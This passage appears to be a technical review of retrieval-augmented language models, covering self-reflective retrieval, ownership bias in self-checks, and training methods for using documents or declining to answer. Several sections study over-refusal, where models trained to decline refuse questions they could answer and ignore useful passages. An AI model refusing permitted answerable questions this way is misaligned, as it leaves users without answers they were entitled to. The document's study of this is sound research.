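When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by guessing. In others, the model combined a fact from the passage with the next one from its memory. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

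Documents also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For GPT-4o, the share fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, but its 100% may reflect the prompt rather than the limits of its knowledge. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents do answer many questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may also increase a model's confidence. They did not measure confidence before and after adding context, but Ozaki and colleagues found that one general model became more confident in wrong answers when they added unrelated texts.

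To reduce wrong answers, Joren and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the generator's confidence in its answer with a separate model's label for whether the documents were sufficient. The regression estimated the risk that each answer was wrong, and the system withheld answers above a chosen risk threshold. When the system answered only the safest questions, adding the label raised Gemma's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone. Gemini gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of questions. The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time. A separate model's judgement of the documents can therefore correct some of the generator's misplaced confidence, provided the generator answers a reasonable share of questions correctly.

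### A generator that had never learned the tokens

Yan and colleagues also replaced Self-RAG's generator with plain Llama 2 7B, which had no training on reflection tokens:

| Method with plain Llama 2 | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Self-RAG | 29.0 | 32.2 | 0.7 | 23.9 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 |

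Self-RAG scored below ordinary RAG on all four tests, while Corrective RAG still scored above ordinary RAG. Yan and colleagues explain that ordinary models have not learned to write the grading tokens that Self-RAG needs. Corrective RAG's grader works with any generator.

The experiment removed the generator's ability to check itself entirely, whereas domain tuning would start from a Self-RAG generator that has it. The result therefore doesn't prove that domain tuning destroys this ability. Tuning might weaken the generator's use of the tokens, particularly if the new data contain none, or it might leave it intact. Nor is the result evidence of overconfidence. A confident model that always chose "true" would get a fair share of PubHealth claims right, so a score of 0.7% means that the system almost never produced a usable answer.

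Damage from domain tuning could be harder to notice, because the model might still put every token in the right place but mark more unsupported answers as supported. A developer could check for this by having people grade a sample of passages and answers, then comparing those grades with the model's tokens from before and after tuning.

### Self-BioRAG and the medical evidence

Some medical versions of self-reflective retrieval do not fine-tune the generator. In *Improving TCM Question Answering through Tree-Organized Self-Reflective Retrieval with LLMs*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4, without any fine-tuning, to discard irrelevant passages, check its answer against the rest and try again if the answer lacked support. Their system improved the best score on a licensing exam in traditional Chinese medicine by 19.85 points. It also used a specially organised collection of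 textbooks, so the gain does not come from reflection alone.

The closest test of a domain-tuned generator is Self-BioRAG, which Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models*. They found that Self-RAG's critic predicted the tokens poorly on biomedical text, so they trained a new one on 5,000 biomedical instructions with labels from GPT-4. They used the new critic to annotate and filter a larger set, which left about 84,000 examples, and trained Self-RAG's generator further on those. For retrieval, they used a medical search model and a collection of research papers, guidelines and textbooks.

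On three sets of medical exam questions, the general Self-RAG averaged 37.8%, below both Llama 2 without retrieval (39.3%) and Llama 2 with ordinary RAG (40.7%). Self-BioRAG averaged 46.5%. The general Self-RAG's lower score may partly reflect worse documents, because it searched Wikipedia while ordinary RAG used a medical collection.

Jeong and colleagues removed the parts of Self-BioRAG one after another. Removing the reflection tokens lowered the average score by 1.3 points. Removing the medical collection lowered it by another 1.6 points, the medical search model by 1.5, and the medical instructions by 2.9. Self-grading therefore contributed less than any of the medical components, although the order of removal can affect these figures.

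They also compared the learned retrieval decision with two fixed rules, using the same tuned generator:

| Rule | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medical part of MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 39.7% | 41.9% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| Always search | 40.1% | 47.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Search when the Retrieve token indicates | 43.6% | 42.1% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| Share of questions searched under the last rule | 12% | 8% | 11% | – |

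On MedMCQA, searching for every question added 5.3 points, while letting the model decide when to search added only 0.2. The medically tuned, self-reflective model clearly skipped searches that would have improved its answers. Jeong and colleagues conclude from the low search rates that these exams require less outside evidence than expected, but the rates measure only how often the model requested a search, not how often one would have helped.

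The gate looks much better on MedQA, where it beat both fixed rules by at least 3.5 points. For searches on 12% of questions to produce a gain of 3.9 points, the passages would have had to correct the answers to about a third of those questions, after subtracting any answers they spoiled. That is possible, but the gate would have to be unusually accurate, and other differences between the runs may have contributed.

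The skipped searches on MedMCQA are consistent with the claim that an overconfident generator defeats self-reflective retrieval, but they don't establish it. Self-BioRAG learned when to produce its Retrieve token by imitating GPT-4's labels, not from its own confidence, so it may have skipped searches because many of its training instructions did not call for one. Jeong and colleagues did not report the model's confidence or calibration. They also retrained the reflection tokens together with the medical knowledge, which gave the generator a better chance of grading itself well than tuning Self-RAG on medical questions and answers alone would.

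A direct test would tune the generator in that way and compare it before and after on questions it answers wrongly from memory. The test would record how often the generator requests a search, how much probability it gives the wrong answer when given a correct passage, and whether its support token marks the resulting answer as supported.

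## Models checking their own answers

A model can approve its own wrong answer because it lacks the information needed to detect the mistake. If its weights hold only the outdated screening age of 50, it has nothing to check the answer against when it rereads it. A model can also be biased, accepting a mistake in text it treats as its own that it would detect in someone else's. Presenting the answer differently can reduce the bias, but missing information has to come from outside the model. In general models, the bias is large when researchers plant the errors, but it seems to explain only a small share of the errors that models make themselves. The main experiments all used general models, so they don't show whether domain tuning changes either cause.

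In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without informative external feedback, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) recounts. Later experiments have tried to find out why.

### The same answer, from the model or from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues first measured how much instruction tuning and the chat template each affect calibration. They tested six open models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat template, and 0.220 with it. Tuning and the template together added 15.8 percentage points, only 2.7 of them from the template. The increase ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B.

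They then showed each tuned model a question with one of its options presented as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

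| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence when the answer was the model's "own" | ECE, model's "own" answer | ECE, user's answer | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The gap was smaller on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and free-text questions, averaging 7.5 to 19.6 points. GPT-5.2 also had a gap of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU.

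Software can apply this finding by putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for the model's confidence. This requires no retraining, and it lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points. With the phrases, the tuned models became better calibrated than the base models, but they remained overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and still 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

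In this test, the software inserted each "own" answer into the model's turn. The model judged all four options this way, including ones it would never have chosen, and three of the four were wrong, so the ECE values do not estimate calibration on answers that a model actually gives. The prompts for the percentage and the phrase also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the gap.

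A lower ECE does not establish that the remedy separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for a self-check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC. Their plots show extra confidence in answers presented as the model's own, whether right or wrong, with little clear separation between the two. The largest difference was in a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The remedy may therefore expose some errors, but a developer would have to measure how many.

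### Errors planted inside and outside the model's reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct errors rather than how confident they are in them. The software planted the same error in one of two places. It either wrote the error into the model's reply and let the model continue, or put it in the user's message and let the model respond. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

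blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 65.2% of school mathematics problems when the user's message contained an error, but only 1.9% when the error was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

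Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On the school mathematics problems, average accuracy after an error presented as the model's own rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for errors in the user's message. Evidently, the models could already correct most of these errors but had not done so.

The two conditions differ in more than whom the text is attributed to. A model continuing its own reply has not been asked to check it and can stop, whereas a model answering a user's message starts a new turn in response to a claim. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of position in the conversation. A retrieval system's self-check is an explicit request, so it is more like the "Wait" condition, and the 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often such checks fail.

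Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common instruction datasets, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% after its "own" errors but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% after the user's errors, and this fall also makes the blind spot look smaller. A medical dataset of questions paired with finished answers contains no corrections either, so tuning on it seems unlikely to remove the blind spot, though Tsui did not test this.

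The speaker's role also affects the model's internal states. Tsui averaged the difference between Llama's hidden states when an error was the user's and when it was the model's "own", then shifted the model towards the user-error state. Accuracy after "own" errors rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

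Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They use ρ to measure how much the model's successive steps amplify an early error, and argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. But in their theory, a word like "Wait" needs a strength of (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to work, which is zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, so any word should work. To account for Tsui's result, they use a ρ of 0.95, at which their own theorem predicts no blind spot. The theory therefore does not yet explain the effect.

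### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one. Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning users can turn on or off, had an average accuracy after "own" errors of 11.7% with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised its accuracy to 86.8%. But a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

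A reasoning model can also recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes planting errors in the written reasoning of several models. On school mathematics, R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in the reasoning, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. A developer who searches the reasoning for expressions of doubt would miss most of these recoveries.

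The evidence is less favourable when a reasoning model judges its own mistakes. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B identified flaws in its own faulty reasoning in 17.3% of trials and in another model's faulty reasoning in 44.1%. The two sets of reasoning were different texts, so the gap may not be due to which model wrote them. A model has also already accepted its own mistakes once, whereas another model's may include some it would never have made.

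### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors help isolate bias because the model can often solve the problem. A model's natural errors include many that it cannot correct, whether they are presented as its own or as the user's. Tsui collected wrong answers that three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had given and left uncorrected, then presented each model's errors to it in the user's message. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 10.8% of 130 factual errors, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 5.3% of 76.

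Changing the speaker therefore left about nine in ten errors in place. Tsui treats the corrected share as a lower limit on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model might have that knowledge and still fail to correct an error. Some corrections could also have come from the second attempt itself rather than the change of speaker. Still, the contrast with the planted errors suggests that, for small models, missing knowledge or a firmly held false belief is a bigger obstacle to correction than having the error presented as their own.

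Self-checking can also make correct answers wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed and revised their own solutions. The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better, for a net accuracy loss of 2.1%. Successful reviews mostly caught errors in formulas, calculations and concepts. The paper's explanation for the loss is that checking a solution in this field takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem. The same probably applies to medical facts, since checking a starting age or a dose requires knowing it.

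As with retrieval, the net effect depends on how many wrong answers the check corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the check corrects 10.8% of its errors, the best rate in Tsui's test. Accuracy rises by 2.2 percentage points if the check makes no right answers wrong, but the gain disappears if it makes 2.7% of the right answers wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors. The study does not directly test whether the same applies to domain tuning, but if tuning also removes the easy errors and leaves the deep ones, a tuned model could answer more questions correctly and still be worse at catching the errors that remain.

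Having a model answer a question again may be a better use of computing time than having it review its first answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-checking methods with repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question several times, using the same number of tokens for both. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons, which used models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Ten of the differences were statistically significant when tested individually, but only two were after correcting for the number of comparisons. Reflexion, a method meant to make a model retry when it judges its own answer wrong, never triggered a retry on the smallest model. Repeated sampling is also limited, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as the one tested by She and colleagues often did on specialist medical questions.

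### Review in a separate session

A stronger form of reframing removes the whole conversation that produced the answer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions:

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
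|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

Measured by F1, which combines the two percentages, reviewing in a new session with only the text did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). A developer who wants two reviews therefore has some reason to run the second in a new session, but the results don't establish that a single review works better there.

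Song's first version reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. The second version excludes one run of the single-review condition because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The new session ranked first in only one of the three runs.

Factual errors were the easiest kind to find, but the new session found 48% of them, compared with 50% for the single review. Hiding the conversation gave the reviewer no additional facts. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs that the reviewer shares with the writer.

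### Self-critique against a word-matching rule

With retrieval, the evidence for a correction may already be in the context, so a check can compare the answer with the passages, as Self-RAG's support token does, instead of relying on the model's memory. This does not always help. In an unpublished draft, *Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale*, Ngam (2026) compared two ways of revising answers from Qwen3-4B, a general model. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its draft and then rewrites it. The other method uses a rule that calculates the share of the draft's content words that appear in any retrieved passage. If the share is among the lowest 40%, the software prompts the model to reread the documents, with a message that it seems to have relied on memory.

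The tests used 300 questions from each of two benchmarks, with three runs per question. These are the changes in citation scores relative to the unrevised answers:

| Retrieved passages | Self-Refine | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five, mostly relevant (ASQA) | −9.4 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| Fifteen, of mixed relevance (GaRAGe) | +2.4 points | +7.1 points |

Ngam attributes the loss to the critiques, which tended to call for more thorough answers. Self-Refine made answers 39% longer and added an average of 1.7 citations, and much of the new material came from memory. Under the overlap rule, the model instead received a fixed instruction to return to the documents. Another model, Claude 4.6, compared pairs of answers without being told which method produced each one. It chose the overlap rule's answer over Self-Refine's in 85.4% of decided cases on ASQA and 58.8% on GaRAGe.

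The instruction may explain more of the improvement than the rule does. On GaRAGe, the answers the rule flagged improved by 7.6 points and those it did not flag by 6.7. According to the draft, unflagged answers should have stayed unchanged, so the software seems to have revised them too. On ASQA, revision helped most where overlap was lowest, which suggests that the rule does carry some information. The benefit was in the citations, since neither method changed how often the ASQA answers contained the right name or phrase.

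*Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) reports that repeated self-critique over the same ten documents increased the share of retrieved content that reached the answer. The gain was about 80% of that from telling the model exactly which reference points it had missed. The measure covers omissions, which a model can find by rereading, but not whether the model notices a false claim.

### When the external check fails too

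A separate model can also miss an answer that came from memory. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed a value in every retrieved passage, so a model that gave the original value must have remembered it. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, then scored each claim against the passages. Neither it nor three other entailment models identified the remembered claims better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.532 even when the checker read only the cited passage, and remembered claims received higher average support scores than claims taken from the documents (0.329 against 0.214).

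The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that fits what it has written, so the cited passage discusses the right subject in similar words and differs only in the value. The cited passage contained the claim's value for 96.5% of the cited claims from documents, but for none of the 35 from memory. Simply searching for the value would have caught all 35 and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the others, though the experiment guaranteed much of that success by removing the original value everywhere. The result also makes Ngam's citation scores less reliable, since they come from the same type of entailment model, although the preferences of Claude 4.6 are consistent with those scores.

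In the screening example, both an overlap rule and a search for the value would wrongly accept 50 as the starting age, because the current USPSTF statement still mentions 50 in its first line. The check has to establish what the number refers to, for example by extracting the starting age for adults at average risk from the document and comparing it with the draft.

### Which errors a new framing can expose

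A wrong answer of 50 may need a different check depending on what the model knows and what the search returned:

| Situation | What could expose the error |
|---|---|
| The model can recall 45 but wrote 50 | Presenting the draft as the user's, adding "Wait", or answering again |
| The model remembers only 50, and a passage gives 45 | Comparing the draft with the passage |
| The model remembers only 50, and no passage gives a starting age | A new search |
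| The model remembers only 50, and the only passage is the 2016 recommendation | A newer document, or a rule that rejects outdated guidelines |

Reframing uses the fewest resources of these checks, and it works best for mistakes in calculation or reasoning, because the model can work through the problem again. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also recommends self-correction for reasoning errors, and external tools for facts. It bases this advice on a classification of failed corrections, of which 32.9% were logical oversights and 22.0% were factual inaccuracies. The advice is therefore more a reasonable inference than a measured result.

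The model's approval does not show which situation applies. A model that has learned only the figure 50 may approve the draft with high confidence, even when the software attributes the draft to the user, because the claim matches its training. A drop in confidence after this reframing is a reason to search, but if the fact could have changed, high confidence does not justify skipping the search.

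## Training models to use documents or to decline to answer

Developers can train a model to write better answers instead of checking finished ones. They can teach it to use a good passage, to ignore a useless one, or to decline when neither its memory nor its documents hold the answer. These goals compete, because a model that learns to fall back on memory when passages are poor may also learn to guess, and a model that learns to decline may reject questions it could answer. The methods below all change how the generator uses its documents, but none trains how the system decides to search or how it checks its own answers. The methods start from general models, and only a few of the experiments adapt those models to a field such as medicine.

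### Training with distractors

Tianjun Zhang and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) in 2024. According to *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), RAFT tunes a model on questions from one field. Some training examples include the document that contains the answer along with distractors, which are documents that do not contain it. Others include only distractors. In Varshney and Yadav's own imitation of RAFT, 20% of the examples include only distractors.

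The model has to produce the right answer whether or not the documents contain it. In the screening example, it would learn to answer 45 both when given the current guideline and when given only articles on other cancers. Training with the irrelevant articles teaches it not to depend on useless text. But if the model did not already know the age, this training also rewards it for giving an answer that neither the documents nor its own knowledge supports.

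Sun and colleagues raise this objection in their paper on Divide-Then-Align, a training method they developed. They tested three methods related to RAFT, namely RAAT, Ret-Robust and ChatQA. RAAT and Ret-Robust never declined a test question, while ChatQA declined 10.2% of the questions that neither source could answer. The original Llama models never declined either, so the results show that this kind of training fails to teach declining, not that it destroys an existing ability.

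### Preference pairs for four situations

Divide-Then-Align sorts questions by whether memory, the retrieved passages, both or neither hold the answer. Its threshold for memory is strict: a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly in all ten attempts without passages. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain or imply the answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 examples. Sun and colleagues then build preference pairs for DPO:

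| Who holds the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | Right answer | Wrong answer written with the passages; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | Right answer | Wrong answers written with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers written with or without the passages; the right answer |

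When neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved passages contain the answer, the training pairs mark even a correct answer as rejected, because Sun and colleagues consider that a correct answer without evidence encourages speculation. The drawback is that the threshold for counting an answer as known is strict, so a model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten is still trained to decline it when the passages do not help.

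The full method combines DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred response and a small loss for predicting which of the four situations applies. Without DPO, the model became too cautious and correctly answered only 38.8% of the questions that at least one source could answer. Without the supervised loss, it declined only 3.5% of the questions that neither source could answer. When Sun and colleagues raised the share of examples that favour declining from 70% to 90%, correct refusals rose only from 65.0% to 65.7%, while correct answers to answerable questions fell from 63.7% to 43.4%.

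### What declining costs

The published rates for RAAT, a version of Llama 2 7B, translate into these outcomes per 1,000 general questions:

| Outcome | RAAT | With Divide-Then-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answer | 462 | 419 |
| Answerable: wrong answer | 196 | 101 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 138 |
| Neither source holds the answer: answered | 342 | 120 |
| Neither source holds the answer: declined | 0 | 222 |

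The model lost 43 right answers and avoided 317 responses that Sun and colleagues count as errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. The totals are then:

RAAT = 462 − 538c

Divide-Then-Align = 419 − 221c

Divide-Then-Align is better if c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, exceeds 43/317, or about 0.14. This is surely true of most medical questions. But the scoring counts any answer as wrong when neither source is classed as holding the correct one, and because the threshold for that classification is strict, some of those answers were right. If a fifth of them were, the break-even value of c would rise to 0.32.

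Training also made the model worse at using documents. On questions that only the passages could answer, its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. In ConfRAG, when the model admits uncertainty, it triggers a search that may still find the answer. Here the search has already happened, so a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

The method lost more right answers outside the training data. On the main test, the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. On HotpotQA, it was 30.4%, compared with 44.3% for RAAT and 52.0% for a version trained on HotpotQA itself. On PubMedQA, a biomedical test that Sun and colleagues treat as a shift from the training data, it fell from 72.6% to 59.1%. The break-even value of c is 0.17 on HotpotQA and 0.37 on PubMedQA, so declining is still worthwhile on both if errors are very harmful.

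### Refusing questions the model could answer

A model can also decline too often without being trained to decline. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave general Qwen and Llama models simple factual questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages came from a search, so they resembled the question. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer when it had no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages.

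These refusals were hardly better than random. The published rates imply that the model refused 54 of the 152 questions it could answer and 55 of the 148 it could not. It also gave wrong answers to half of the questions it could answer, up from 21.7% without passages, so relying more on memory would have helped here.

Zhou and colleagues then compared several kinds of training. R-tuning uses questions without passages and teaches the model to say that it does not know whenever its own answer was wrong. The other versions had passages in their training examples. These percentages follow from the published rates:

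| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers, ten irrelevant passages | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | Right answers, one relevant passage among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 36% | 37% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 8% | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| Irrelevant passages; decline if memory lacks the answer | 33% | 27% | 58% | 64% |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages; always answer | 43% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
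| Both of the previous two sets | 41% | 2% | 10% | 83% |

The two refusal columns also refer to the test with ten irrelevant passages, and "answerable" means answerable from memory.

Training on irrelevant passages made refusals better targeted, but it lowered the share of right answers from 86% to 64% when a relevant passage was present. Zhou and colleagues explain that the model tends to refuse questions it cannot answer from memory and to ignore the passage that would have helped. Training a model to decline can therefore make it ignore useful documents out of caution, just as overconfidence can.

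Whether wrong answers or unnecessary refusals matter more depends on the search system. With ten irrelevant passages, the version trained to decline does better than the one that always answers if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.30 times the value of a right one. With one relevant passage among the ten, the penalty has to be more than 3.3 times that value. A developer who has a good search index and trains a model to decline on bad passages could easily lose more from missed right answers than they gain from avoided wrong ones.

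Zhou and colleagues reduced needless refusals by adding confidence thresholds. Their software compares the model's uncertainty with and without passages to infer whether its memory or the passages can supply an answer, and makes declining an option only if neither seems sufficient. With this method, the model that had been trained to decline refused 17.6% of answerable questions, down from 46.2% with a single threshold. The share of responses that were either right answers or proper refusals rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. This test used only irrelevant passages. The method also relies on the model's confidence in its memory, so a model with high confidence in the outdated screening age could still pass the first threshold and answer 50.

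### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary tuning with documents can make a model less accurate when it answers without them. In Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues' *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was right on 69.7% of the questions it attempted without documents. After tuning on existing answers with retrieved documents attached, the figure fell to 44.5%. If a retrieval gate skipped a search, such a model would have to answer from memory, which it now does less accurately.

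Their alternative trains the model on its own text. The model answers each training question several times, with and without documents, and compares its attempts with a reference answer. It is then trained on the best match, or on a refusal it wrote if no attempt is right. Accuracy without documents was 65.9% after this training, and 71.1% when Finlayson and colleagues used DPO.

With documents, the trained 8B model was right on 80.6% of the questions it attempted, compared with 75.9% before training and 79.2% after ordinary tuning with documents. The method therefore helps with both using documents and declining, but many refusals remain unnecessary, since the original model could correctly answer 51.4% of the questions that the trained model declined. The tests covered nine question sets, mostly of general knowledge, and only Llama 3 models, so they provide little evidence about whether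 the method would work in a specialist field.

### TriageRAG separates reading failures from search failures

TriageRAG adapts a general model to a field for which the developer has documents but no questions. The model writes questions from the documents, then answers each one four times without passages and four times with the top five search results. The software sorts the questions by the results:

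| Group | Condition | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Known | At least three of four answers right without passages | A few examples, to preserve the skill |
| Solved | Not known, but the search finds the answer and the model uses it at least three times | A few examples, to preserve the skill |
| Reading failure | Not known; the search finds the answer, but the model uses it less often | Give the right answer beside the retrieved passages |
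| Search failure | Not known; the search misses the answer | Give the right answer beside the useless passages |

Reading failures occurred on only 4% to 6% of the questions in science and computer science. In medicine, search failures occurred on 29%. These counts give little support to the idea that the main problem is models ignoring documents, although questions written from a single passage are probably easier to answer from that passage than a real user's questions would be.

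The main comparison is with SimRAG, an earlier method that keeps a question only if the search finds its source passage. Every training example in SimRAG therefore comes with useful evidence. These are average accuracies for Qwen3-4B after one round of training:

| Version | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 52.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% |
| Untuned, with passages | 61.7% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
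| SimRAG | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Random choice of questions | 64.2% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| Imitation of RAFT | 64.1% | – | 67.3% |
| TriageRAG | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| TriageRAG with the right passage added to search failures | 63.7% | 84.3% | 61.9% |

In the last row, Varshney and Yadav replaced the useless passages with useful ones, and most of the advantage over SimRAG disappeared. Random choice and the RAFT imitation also include examples with useless passages, and both came close to TriageRAG. The sorting itself added at most 0.7 points with this model, but 2.3 points in computer science with the larger Qwen3-8B.

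These models were fine-tuned for specific domains, so they provide more direct evidence about specialist generators than most experiments with general models. Training only on useful passages made them rely too heavily on retrieved text, which is the opposite of overconfidence in memory. Fixing the search system proved harder, and medical accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.1% when Varshney and Yadav trained that system on the search failures.

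TriageRAG teaches a model to answer when search fails, while Divide-Then-Align teaches a model to decline in similar cases. TriageRAG's tests cannot show which approach is better, because they use multiple-choice and yes/no questions and penalize a wrong guess no more than a refusal. TriageRAG also trains the model to state facts it often had not learned, a kind of training that Kaplan and colleagues linked to forgetting. Varshney and Yadav trained and tested separately within each field, so they did not measure transfer between fields.

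KaFT, a 2025 method by Qihuang Zhong and colleagues, also adapts domain tuning to what the model already knows. According to Varshney and Yadav, it weights labelled examples by how much the model's memory conflicts with the context.

### TRACE learns from debates about conflicting answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, collect more detailed training material by having models debate. In their method, TRACE, the model they want to train answers a question with passages, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The debates produce right answers, wrong answers and cases in which the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Leaving out the weights for different kinds of example, the main loss is:

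loss = −log p(right answer) − λ × log(1 − p(wrong answer))

The first term rewards the right answer and the second penalises the wrong one, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If the model moved from the correct answer, 45, to 50 during a debate about screening, training would make 45 more likely and 50 less likely. The counterfactual augmentation that Goyal and colleagues tried also used false passages, but it rewarded the answer in the passage, whereas TRACE rewards the true answer. After training, the model answers alone.

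The main test used ConFiQA, a benchmark with original and altered passages. These are averages over its three kinds of question for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary prompt with passages | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 22.6% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% |

TRACE improved both the use of good documents and the resistance to bad ones, which a fixed instruction to trust one source cannot do. But the score with false passages was 41.4%, well above the 28.0% the model achieved from memory, and better judgement between the two sources cannot explain the whole difference. Training may also have taught the model relevant facts or the expected wording, and some altered passages still contain useful true statements.

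Part of the gain also comes from getting the model to finish its answers. Conflict training sometimes made it stop early, for example writing "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". Removing the extra loss terms that discourage this lowered the average score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it only to 62.8%.

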